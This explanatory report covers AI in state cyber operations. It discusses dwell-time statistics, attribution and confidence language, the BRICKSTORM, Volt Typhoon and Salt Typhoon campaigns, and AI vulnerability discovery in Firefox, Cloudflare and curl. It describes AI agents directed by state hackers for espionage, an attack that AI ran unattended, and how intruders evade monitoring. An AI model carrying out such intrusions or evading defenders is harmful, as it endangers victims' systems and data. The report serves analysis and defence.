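# AI in State Cyber Operations: Vulnerability Discovery, Patching and Staying Undetected

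## What counts as an undetected operation?

A state cyber operation is an intrusion into someone else's computers that a government carries out itself or pays others to carry out. Governments have run such operations for decades, mostly to spy. More recently their hackers have used AI, chiefly language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write and analyse prose and code. Some of these models work as AI agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps toward a goal. Whether an operation run with such help can stay hidden for long depends partly on software, since intruders often get in through its mistakes, and partly on the people who look for intruders. It also depends on what "hidden" means, because some facts about an operation can be widely known while others stay secret.

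### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its design that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Programmers usually introduce flaws without noticing, and a flaw can sit in a product for years before anyone finds it. A finder who wants the flaw fixed reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Those who want to use the flaw keep it secret and write an exploit, which is working code or input that takes advantage of it. A flaw is a zero-day while the maker does not know of it, or while attackers are using it before a fix exists.

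Once the maker knows about the flaw, it can write and release a patch. On machines where nobody has installed the patch, the flaw is now an n-day, meaning it is public but still open. The patch can also help attackers, since anyone can compare the software before and after and try to work out what the mistake was. Security researchers track how quickly exploitation follows using the time to exploit, the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation. The number is negative if the exploitation came first, which happens often. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, put the average at about minus seven days.

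The best-known figures on how long a flaw stays secret when its finder does not disclose it are old. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, got access to more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 that a vulnerability research group had collected. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, and the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Forty percent were still not publicly known. But SiliconANGLE (2017) reported from the same study that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years, so a government that hoards a flaw has little idea how long it will stay secret.

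A flaw can stop being secret through rediscovery, when someone else independently finds it. RAND's presentation of the work, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), measures this as a "collision rate", the share of flaws that others find and disclose within a given period. All of these numbers describe one group's collection and predate language models that can search code for mistakes.

### The course of an intrusion

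An intrusion has stages too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, drew up a general framework that describes these stages and lists the objectives an intruder may pursue along the way (ODNI, 2017). Before entry, the intruder develops resources and learns about the particular victim. The intruder then gets in, expands from the first machine to others, and establishes persistence, meaning continued access that survives restarts, updates and attempts at removal. After that, depending on the purpose, the intruder may copy data out, alter or destroy something, use the victim to reach the next one, or wait.

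Attackers do not always need a software flaw to get in. Exploits were the most common way in among the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32 percent. In another 11 percent, the attackers persuaded someone over the telephone to help them. This matters for secrecy because an intruder who logs in with a real employee's password has not used a zero-day, and even the best patching would not have kept that intruder out.

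For finer detail, investigators use MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts a year of AI-assisted attacks into ATT&CK's categories. It was written for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

### Why states intrude, and how long they need to hide

Espionage is the usual reason for staying undetected. A spy who reads a ministry's mail learns more with every month of access, and loses that access when the ministry notices. Long secrecy is therefore very valuable, but it isn't always necessary, since a few undetected days may be enough to copy a single archive.

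Access that a state prepares for a later conflict has to stay secret longer than access for any of the other purposes. Hackers enter, say, a power company or a port and then do nothing visible, so that their government could disrupt it in a war. The access is useless if the victim removes it a week before the war, and nobody knows when the war will start. This kind of operation also ends the most visibly, because people notice a disruption such as a blackout.

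Theft of money, for which North Korea is notorious, usually has to stay hidden only until the money is out of reach, since the missing funds reveal it anyway. An exception is the IT workers North Korea places in foreign companies under false identities, whose salaries continue only as long as the employer suspects nothing. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects it, was 122 days both for these workers and for espionage, compared with 14 days across all intrusions. Ordinary criminals lower the overall median. Kutscher says criminal groups sought immediate impact while espionage groups sought persistence, often on edge devices, which are equipment at the border of a network, such as routers, that often cannot run security software.

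### Four meanings of "undetected"

In the plainest sense, an operation is undetected when the victim does not know about the intrusion. Dwell time measures this kind of secrecy, the kind spies care about most from day to day.

An operation can also be undetected in the sense that people know it happened but not who did it. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, divides attribution, the judgment about who is behind an operation, into tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. Identifying the responsible party involves law and politics as well as technical evidence. A government that wants to retaliate needs to know who that party is, but it may have to settle for much less. In November 2026, Google announced that it had found an attack that AI ran from end to end. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers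 ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that the attribution rested on Russian-language comments in the code. Google named no group or state. Comments in Russian suggest a Russian speaker, but they don't establish that the Russian government was involved, and anyone could have written them. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect authorship to become harder to trace as machines act at scale for a small number of people. Lin points out that attackers can't be sure of staying anonymous either, and in his view deterrence depends entirely on that risk.

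Investigators may detect an operation and name the government behind it without realising that AI did part of the work. In May 2026 Google said it had "high confidence" that AI had helped to find and build one zero-day exploit. TechRepublic's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Build Zero-Day Exploit* reports that the clues included textbook-like formatting and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. If the attackers had removed those clues, Google might have missed the AI's role, so counts of AI-assisted operations are probably too low. Counts could also be too high if investigators credit AI with work it didn't do. Just Security notes that when Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack in August 2026, the account of what the agents did came from a private AI company's analysis.

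Finally, the software's maker may still not know about the flaw. This can remain secret after the operation that used the flaw has ended, and for a state with other targets it may be the most valuable of the four secrets.

In an invented case, one country's intelligence service wants to read the mail of a neighbour's fisheries ministry before a treaty negotiation. In January its operators use an AI agent to find a zero-day in the ministry's VPN appliance, the device staff use to connect from home, and they get in. For eight months the operation is hidden in every sense. In September an administrator notices an unusual amount of data leaving the network and calls investigators, who find the intruder within days.

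The ministry now knows about the intrusion, and the spying is over. But the ministry keeps its logs for only 90 days, a standard period that Kutscher criticises because it leaves victims of long intrusions unable to find out how the intruder got in. So nobody finds the flaw or tells the appliance's maker, and the same exploit still works against the maker's other customers. The investigators suspect the neighbour because of the treaty but cannot prove it, and no one thinks to ask whether AI was involved.

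The secrets could just as well come out in another order. If an unconnected researcher had reported the flaw in March, the maker would have released a patch and the ministry would have installed it, but the intruder would have stayed, because their access no longer depended on the flaw. If the company behind the AI model had noticed in April what the operators were doing and closed their account, it would have known that AI was involved, and might have had a fair idea who was responsible, months before the ministry knew anything. If the operators had instead used an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, no such company would have been monitoring them.

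### How much of the work AI does

"AI-assisted" covers everything from a hacker who asks a chatbot to fix a script to a system that attacks strangers while its owner sleeps. It helps to sort cases by who carries out the steps and who decides on the next one:

- Advice and coding help. A person asks a model questions or has it write code, and does the hacking.
- Single tasks. AI carries out one piece of the operation by itself, and people or ordinary programs do the rest.
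- Directed agents. AI agents carry out many connected steps while a person sets the targets and steps in at some points.
- Undirected agents. The agents take the intrusion from start to finish and nobody steps in.

There are published cases of all of these. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026) reports that a North Korean group used Google's Gemini model to profile people it wanted to target, which is an example of using AI for advice. Kutscher reports malware from 2025 that calls on a language model while it is running, which is an example of handing a single task to AI. In a case Anthropic made public in November 2025, a China-linked group directed AI agents, using Claude for espionage with minimal human input.

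The last category had no known cases until recently. Early in 2026, TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* described a review that distinguished AI that assists from AI that executes, and that reported no known fully autonomous attack. Google's November case made that statement out of date, but Google did not tie the case to a state, so it does not show a government working this way.

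Even in the Google case, "without a human in the loop" needs qualifying, because people wrote the system and started it, and its configuration file contained instructions for a human user. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper on security tools, warns against confusing automation with autonomy. In its ranking, a system can plan, scan, exploit and mitigate without counting as autonomous. The Google attack clearly ran unattended, but that doesn't establish how much the system decided for itself.

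An operation higher on the scale is also not necessarily more dangerous. A model that finds one good zero-day for a patient human spy has done only one task, but it may do more harm than many agents trying well-known flaws on whatever websites they find.

### What "high" and "moderate" confidence mean

Because so much of this is inference, threat reports often attach a confidence level to their judgments. The security company Sophos defines these levels in unusual detail in its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, based on the US intelligence scale. High confidence generally means sound argument, consistent reporting from several good sources, few gaps and little potential for deception. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence, and some of it may support a different conclusion.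 Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, dated or doubtful. Sophos adds that even a high-confidence judgment "might be wrong".

Lee's *Structuring Cyber Threat Intelligence Assessments* gives an example of a low-confidence assessment, the bottom of the scale. A company finds a group's malware on one of its systems and concludes that the group was targeting it. The malware is certainly there, but the company may have been a random victim.

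US intelligence agencies distinguish confidence from likelihood, though the two are easily confused. Likelihood is the probability of an event, while confidence reflects the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) ties likelihood terms to numbers: "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. It also forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The two still constrain each other. In an example from National Intelligence University (2024) about two imaginary countries, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and then add that confidence in this judgment is moderate. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low.

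The same paper, from 2019, sharply criticises how the system works in practice. It says the directive behind the standards never defined the confidence levels, agencies disagreed about the criteria, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". If the agencies that set the scale could not agree on it, two companies are unlikely to mean the same thing by "high". On attribution specifically, Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes a debate over whether words for the likelihood of future events are suitable for judging who did something in the past. It also notes that intelligence assessments do not have to meet a court's standard of proof.

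Readers of such reports should check which claim a stated confidence level applies to. In May 2026, Google expressed "high confidence" that AI had played a part in building an exploit, and that confidence did not depend on knowing who built it. In the fisheries ministry's case, investigators could have high confidence that someone stole the mail, moderate confidence at best that the neighbour did it, and no view on whether AI was used. Governments seldom state a confidence level at all. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that states gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few of the public accusations it examined.

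## How long do state intrusions stay hidden?

Mandiant's figures for dwell time start in 2011, before attackers had language models to help them, so they are a useful baseline. If a state operation run with AI stays hidden for a year, we can only judge whether AI made a difference if we know how long state operations stayed hidden without it.

### Mandiant's figures

Among the victims Mandiant investigated in 2011, the median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before detection, was 416 days. It fell to 205 days in 2014, 78 in 2018, 24 in 2020 and 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Kutscher.

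Victims also got better at noticing intrusions themselves, though not steadily. They made 6 percent of the discoveries in 2011, 62 percent in 2017, 37 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2025. In 2025, outsiders such as the police or a security company alerted the victim in 34 percent of cases, and the attacker did so in 14 percent, typically with a ransom note.

Intrusions discovered in 2025 had lasted a median of 9 days when the victim found them, 25 days when an outsider reported them, and 7 days when the attacker announced them. Spies have no reason to announce an intrusion, so a ministry has to rely on its own staff or a tip from outside to discover one.

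The 2025 cases were spread very widely around the median of 14 days. Kutscher separates out ransomware, in which attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand payment:

| Time before discovery | All cases | Ransomware | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 6 months to a year | 5.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
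| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |

About 6 percent of the intrusions had lasted more than a year, down from about a fifth in 2018 and 2019. Very long stays have become rarer, at least among the intrusions that somebody eventually finds.

UltraViolet Cyber's *PRC-Nexus Dwell Time Statistics* (2026) calls much of this progress a "statistical illusion". The security company argues that ransomware gangs, who want to strike quickly, came to dominate investigators' cases and lowered the median dwell time, while spies stayed hidden as long as before. The argument is reasonable, but the table gives it only limited support for 2025. Ransomware made up 13 percent of Mandiant's investigations that year, and 59 percent of the other intrusions were also discovered within 30 days.

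The claim about spies is better supported. Espionage intrusions in 2025 went undetected for a median of 122 days, almost nine times the overall median. Kutscher attributes the recent rise in the overall median largely to espionage and to North Korea's IT workers. That rise could have happened without any group getting better at hiding, because espionage groups now make up a larger share of intruders and stay hidden longer than most. They were 16 percent of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8 percent the year before.

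State-linked hackers don't always want to stay in a network for long. The security company Darktrace reviewed unusual activity in its customers' networks from July 2022 to September 2025 and tied dozens of intrusions to China with medium to high confidence. Jones and Potter (2026), who work for Darktrace, sort these intrusions into two kinds in *How Chinese-Nexus Cyber Operations Have Evolved*. In "smash and grab" operations, the hackers often took data within 48 hours, and the median compromise lasted about 10 days. In "low and slow" operations, they kept their access for months or even years. Jones and Potter think the same organisations use both approaches and choose between them according to the value of the target and the urgency of the job.

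In one of the slow cases, the intruder took full control of the victim's environment and resurfaced more than 600 days later. UltraViolet Cyber reported these results as a median of 10 days for Chinese intrusions generally, with a "long tail" beyond 600 days, but the 10 days apply only to the fast operations and the 600 days come from that single case. Slow operations were less common in Darktrace's data, which could mean they are rare or hard to find.

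### BRICKSTORM, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The best-documented long intrusions of recent years involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets an intruder return to a machine and give it commands. From March 2025, Mandiant investigated a series of BRICKSTORM intrusions at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reported that the intruders had gone unnoticed for 393 days on average. This figure is not directly comparable with Mandiant's medians, because a few very long cases can pull an average up.

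The intruders targeted the email of particular people, including developers, system administrators and people whose work fit China's economic and espionage interests. In several cases they also downloaded companies' internal source code, which Yoder and colleagues suggest could help them find new zero-days. Mandiant suspects a link to China, but even with this much evidence it has been revising its view of which group was responsible. It first attributed the campaign to UNC5221 and related clusters of activity, and Kutscher now attributes it to UNC6201, which overlaps with UNC5221.

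The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handled one BRICKSTORM case itself and published unusually exact dates. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Canada's cyber security centre, reports that the intruders used the backdoor from at least April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025, or nearly 17 months. The earliest activity CISA could date was on 11 April 2024, when the intruders used a web server they already controlled. CISA could not establish how or when they had gained that control, so the intrusion lasted at least that long. The three agencies attribute the activity to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, without Mandiant's qualifier "suspected".

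Volt Typhoon, another group that US agencies tie to the Chinese state, stayed much longer. In February 2024, US agencies reported in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access...*, a warning about attacks on critical infrastructure, that they had seen indications of the group keeping its access to some victims for "at least five years". Other writers, including UltraViolet Cyber, often restate this as "up to five years", turning a minimum into a maximum. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were on Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific.

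Once inside a network, Volt Typhoon did little beyond collecting passwords, learning the network's layout, and returning from time to time to check that its access still worked. At one victim it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. The agencies saw little sign of ordinary spying and concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis. Such preparation has to stay hidden the longest, but it is also easier to hide, because an intruder who takes almost nothing gives the victim little to notice.

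The group usually called Salt Typhoon broke into telephone and internet companies. In the NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), agencies from 13 countries described activity that partly overlaps with this group's. They traced it back to at least 2021 and linked it to three Chinese companies that supply China's intelligence services. The stolen data could let those services follow people's communications and movements around the world.

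It is less clear how long the intruders were in any one telephone company's network. US officials discovered the telecoms campaign in late spring 2024, up to two years after it began, according to SecureWorld's *Salt Typhoon Expands Espionage Campaign, Targets Cisco Routers*. UltraViolet Cyber mentions an unnamed major telecoms company where the group had been present for three years. Both figures are consistent with the agencies' starting date of 2021, since a campaign can run for years while its operators move from one victim to the next.

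These hackers got in through publicly known flaws, one of them catalogued in 2018, and through other weaknesses that the owners could have avoided. The agencies had not seen them use any zero-days, so the hackers evidently didn't need an AI that finds unknown flaws.

Other countries besides China also have patient hackers. Kutscher describes two groups that kept their access to some victims for several years. One is a suspected Iranian group that targets aerospace and defence companies, often through less well-defended suppliers. The other, which Mandiant does not name, probably works for a state.

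### Why nobody noticed

These intruders spent much of their time on equipment that nobody was monitoring. Companies usually monitor laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do and flags suspicious behavior. Edge devices and the systems that host virtual machines often cannot run it. BRICKSTORM's operators concentrated on such equipment, while Salt Typhoon worked from the telephone companies' routers.

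Many victims did not have a complete list of these devices. Yoder and colleagues advise companies to start by making one, and to look for appliances that were supposed to be switched off but are still running. Without a list, defenders may also struggle to follow up on an alarm. Kutscher describes defenders who spot suspicious activity on a machine and then lose time because they can't work out what the machine is or who is responsible for it.

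When the intruders moved on to better-monitored computers, they often used real employees' accounts and the administration tools already installed there. Volt Typhoon rarely used malware after getting in. When there is no malware, a security program that looks for known malicious files finds nothing, and a person reading the logs sees what looks like an administrator at work. To spot the intrusion, that person would need to know what the real administrator normally does.

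Records of an intrusion don't last long. Organisations usually keep logs for only 90 days, to save money. Some keep them for 360 days, but the average BRICKSTORM intrusion stays hidden for longer than that. EDR systems often store alerts for 180 days or more, but they usually keep the detailed records behind those alerts for only 7 to 30 days.

Victims who never learn how an intruder got in can't be confident that they have shut the intruder out. The agencies that investigated Salt Typhoon describe how it got in as a "critical information gap". Even when there are logs, they may be of little use. In one Mandiant case, all traffic to the cloud from a compromised part of the network appeared to come from a single address, so investigators could not tell which machines the intruder was using.

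States managed these long stays without AI, so a long stay is poor evidence that AI helped an intruder to hide. Volt Typhoon was inside some of its victims' networks by early 2019, years before language models could write useful code, and it used stolen passwords and ordinary tools to stay there. Mandiant did see attackers using AI in 2025, but Kutscher does not consider that the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

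### Why dwell time understates secrecy

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody has discovered, so the statistics leave out intruders who are still hidden in a network and those who left unnoticed. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the backdoor was already gone from the victim's systems and investigators learned of it only from copies in old backups, so similar intrusions at victims without such backups might never have been counted.

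Discovered intrusions can also look shorter than they were. Investigators count from the earliest sign of the intruder they can find, which may date from long after the break-in if older logs are gone. CISA's web server case shows how this can happen even in a careful investigation.

A further bias would remain even if every investigator had perfect logs. Suppose states begin using a new kind of operation, and its intrusions start at an even rate over two years. Each stays hidden for a random time that averages 24 months. These times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of discovery in the next month stays at about 4 percent no matter how long the intruder has been inside. The true median is then 24 × ln 2, or 16.6 months, which is lower than the average because a minority of intrusions stay hidden for a very long time.

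At the end of the two years, an investigator gathers every case discovered so far. The probability that an intrusion that began *u* months ago has been found is 1 − e^(−u/24). Averaging this over *u* from 0 to 24 gives 1/e, so victims have found 37 percent of the intrusions and the other 63 percent are still running.

The investigator's 37 percent over-represent short stays. A stay of *t* months can end within the 24-month period only if it begins in the first 24 − *t* months, so a 20-month stay must begin in the first four months, while a one-month stay can begin at almost any time. Once we allow for this, the share of discovered cases that lasted less than *t* months is (t/24) × e^(1 − t/24). This share reaches one half at about 5.6 months, which the investigator reports as the median dwell time. The true median is about three times as long.

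Every intruder in the example faced the same risk of discovery each month, so those in the collection were caught through bad luck, not because they were clumsier. Those still hidden have already been inside for a median of 9.1 months, longer than most of the discovered intrusions lasted.

The bias shrinks as the investigator waits, though it takes years to do so. With the same assumptions, and with new intrusions continuing to start at the same rate, the figures develop like this:

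| Years since the first intrusion | Share discovered | Median dwell time of discovered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 3.1 months |
| 2 | 37% | 5.6 months |
| 5 | 63% | 10.1 months |
| 10 | 80% | 13.1 months |

The median rises from 3.1 months to 10.1 although nothing about the intruders has changed, so an observer might well conclude, wrongly, that they were learning to hide better. The same problem affects operations in which AI agents do most of the work, because they are new. The earliest case that Anthropic has described became public only in November 2025. If the first known cases are short, they will be weak evidence of how long such operations usually last, and if later ones are longer, the passage of time could be the whole explanation.

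Mandiant's yearly figures are less biased in this way than the example, because they cover every intrusion that Mandiant identified during the year, whenever it began. If a kind of operation has continued at a steady rate for a long time, each year's discoveries include old intrusions as well as new ones, and the median would be accurate if every intrusion were eventually found. If espionage were increasing, the median would be too low, because recent intrusions, which can only have short dwell times so far, would be overrepresented. The figures also omit intrusions that nobody ever finds.

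At least one error runs in the opposite direction and would make the median too high for intrusions in general. When security software stops an intruder within minutes, the victim has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the figures probably also leave out the shortest intrusions. This matters less for the long state operations, where the missing cases are mostly ones that lasted longer or that nobody found.

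One partial check is to search for past intrusions that nobody suspected. Yoder and colleagues published rules for recognising the BRICKSTORM backdoor, and several organisations found it by scanning their backups. Such a search can uncover an intrusion after its logs have expired and the intruder has gone. But it only works for malware that investigators can already recognise, so it would help little against a group like Volt Typhoon, which seldom leaves malware behind.

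## How good is AI at finding unknown flaws?

The BRICKSTORM intruders downloaded companies' source code, perhaps to search it for zero-days. A search like that used to take people with rare skills weeks or months. Language models can now do a large part of it, and since early 2026 they have found thousands of real flaws, some in software that experts had inspected for decades. The number of dangerous flaws is less certain, because companies that sell the models do much of the counting.

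### How a model searches

Before language models, programmers relied mainly on two kinds of automated tool. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs to find ones that crash it. A static analyser examines the code without running it and flags patterns that often cause errors. Both have found many flaws, but neither has much information about what the program is supposed to do. A fuzzer's random inputs also rarely trigger a flaw that appears only when several unusual conditions hold at once.

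A language model can review code more like a human does. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how this works at Anthropic. The model reads the program, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess. If the guess is wrong, it tries again. It finally reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a demonstration. Another copy of the model then judges whether the flaw is real and important, which filters out bugs that would affect almost nobody.

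Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, which transfers data over the internet and has more than twenty billion installations. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lists several things that AI tools can do and older analysers could not, such as detecting when code does not match the comment beside it or departs from a protocol's specification. But Stenberg has never seen an AI tool report a new kind of flaw, only more instances of familiar ones.

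The testing step reduced false alarms the most. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that Mozilla had experimented with older models such as GPT-4, which only read the code, but so many of their findings were wrong that using them widely was impractical. That changed once models could write and run their own test cases and discard suspected flaws they couldn't reproduce.

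Ordinary software can confirm memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. No such check exists for flaws like a mistake in the rules about who may log in, so a person usually has to decide whether they are real.

By contrast, *Project Glasswing* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reports more false positives in programs written in C and C++, where most memory errors occur. Anthropic and Cloudflare are probably counting different things. Anthropic's 112 bugs had already passed a test, while Cloudflare seems to include suspected bugs that had not, and C code has more places where a model might suspect one. Cloudflare warns that a model asked to find bugs will find them "whether the code has any or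 not".

### From a contest to real software

The first large public trial was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers. Without human help, the systems had to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in copies of real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. In the final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

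In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a database program inside most phones and browsers, before the faulty version reached users. In July 2025 Google reported another SQLite flaw, which it believed attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

Models then improved quickly. On CyberGym, an academic test made from known flaws, they went from finding under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A model's training data may include descriptions of the flaws in such tests, so Carlini and colleagues prefer to look for zero-days, which nobody has written about.

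### What Project Glasswing found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and decided it was too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic instead gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. In June it extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, as Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

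Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most of the partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and found 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model estimated to be high or critical. The Hacker News (2026) presented the 6,202 as part of the 10,000, but Anthropic describes the serious open-source flaws as additional to those it found for partners.

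The figure of 10,000 is hard to assess because the partners examined their own software and Anthropic withheld the details. It did so to keep attackers from using them before users installed the fixes.

Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source findings by hand. They found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, and that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4 percent rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that they included nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

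That estimate assumes that the sample is representative of the unchecked findings. Anthropic does not describe the sample as random, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that the most severe findings went to human reviewers first. If that continued, the unchecked findings probably contain a smaller share of serious flaws. Reviewers also agreed with the model's severity ratings less often in May than in April. In April, they agreed exactly with the model's rating on 89 percent of 198 reports. In the May sample, they rated 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, or 31 percent, below high.

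By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. Outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of them and accepted 94.2 percent of those as real. The new figure covers flaws of every severity, so it doesn't show that the models became more accurate after May. Anthropic had passed 5,087 findings to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. It had sent 3,225 of these without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and it knew of patches for 629.

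Some of the finds are serious. A flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, allowed an attacker to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A fake bank site could have looked genuine. wolfSSL has since patched the flaw. Anthropic's dashboard also lists two high-severity flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Either could have given an ordinary user more control over the machine.

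### What a search costs

The best-known find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, but this flaw was the most serious.

The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Anyone who wants a flaw like this has to budget for the whole search. Even so, $20,000 is a small sum for an intelligence agency, and the search also yields the other findings.

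Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, cost about $10,000. One result was a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed because it is triggered only by a kind of video that nobody would normally make. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit, so it is better evidence of what older tools miss than of serious danger.

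These sums appear to cover only the use of the model. Anthropic also pays outside firms to check the findings, and maintainers then spend time on each report.

### Firefox and Cloudflare

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

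Some outsiders at first suspected that most of these bugs were minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that Mozilla had credited Claude with only three CVEs (entries in the public register of vulnerabilities). Mozilla later explained that it groups the bugs its own teams find, so a single CVE can cover more than 150. The three crediting Claude came from a separate batch Anthropic had sent earlier. This explanation and the severity ratings answer the objection fairly well.

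Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs that normal browsing could trigger and that cause certain kinds of crash. It doesn't need to have seen a bug used in an attack, and it generally doesn't build exploits to see what an attacker could do. Firefox also runs the code that displays web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few powers over the rest of the computer. An attacker normally has to combine several flaws to get out, so the 180 high-rated bugs provide far fewer than 180 ways into someone's computer.

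Mozilla also learned from the models' failures that an earlier design change was working. Human researchers had previously found several ways out of the sandbox that relied on the same weakness, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design instead of fixing each one separately. In its logs, Mozilla saw that the models had tried this kind of escape many times and that the new design had stopped them.

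Anthropic notes that Mozilla, using a newer model, found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The newer model surely accounts for part of the increase, but Mozilla had also become much better at directing the models and filtering their output, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity, and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own account is more mixed. It had tuned its search to over-report, and it writes that models' tentative findings vastly outnumber the solid ones. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models in this respect, because its reports contained fewer hedges and were easier to reproduce. When Cloudflare let the model write patches,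 a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

### What curl's maintainers found

curl offers a useful outside check, since its maintainers publish their verdicts and have tried AI tools from several companies. For a long time AI mostly caused them trouble, because people sent in chatbot-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. At the end of January 2026, Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in order to discourage bad reports. The programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. Then, around March, the project entered what Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, calls "high quality chaos".

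By May, OpenAI's Codex Security and tools from the companies AISLE and Zeropath had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl. Probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities. Someone with access to Mythos Preview then scanned curl and sent Stenberg a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was a bug with no security consequences. Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing", although he considers modern AI tools in general far better than the older analysers.

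A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. By the time of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, the project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. The release after the Mythos Preview scan fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. AISLE, which has an interest in the comparison, says it found six of them. Most of the 18 were presumably already in the code that Mythos Preview had scanned, so one nearly clean scan is poor evidence that a program is safe. The other tools had examined curl first, when it still had bugs that were easier to find, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview is the weaker tool.

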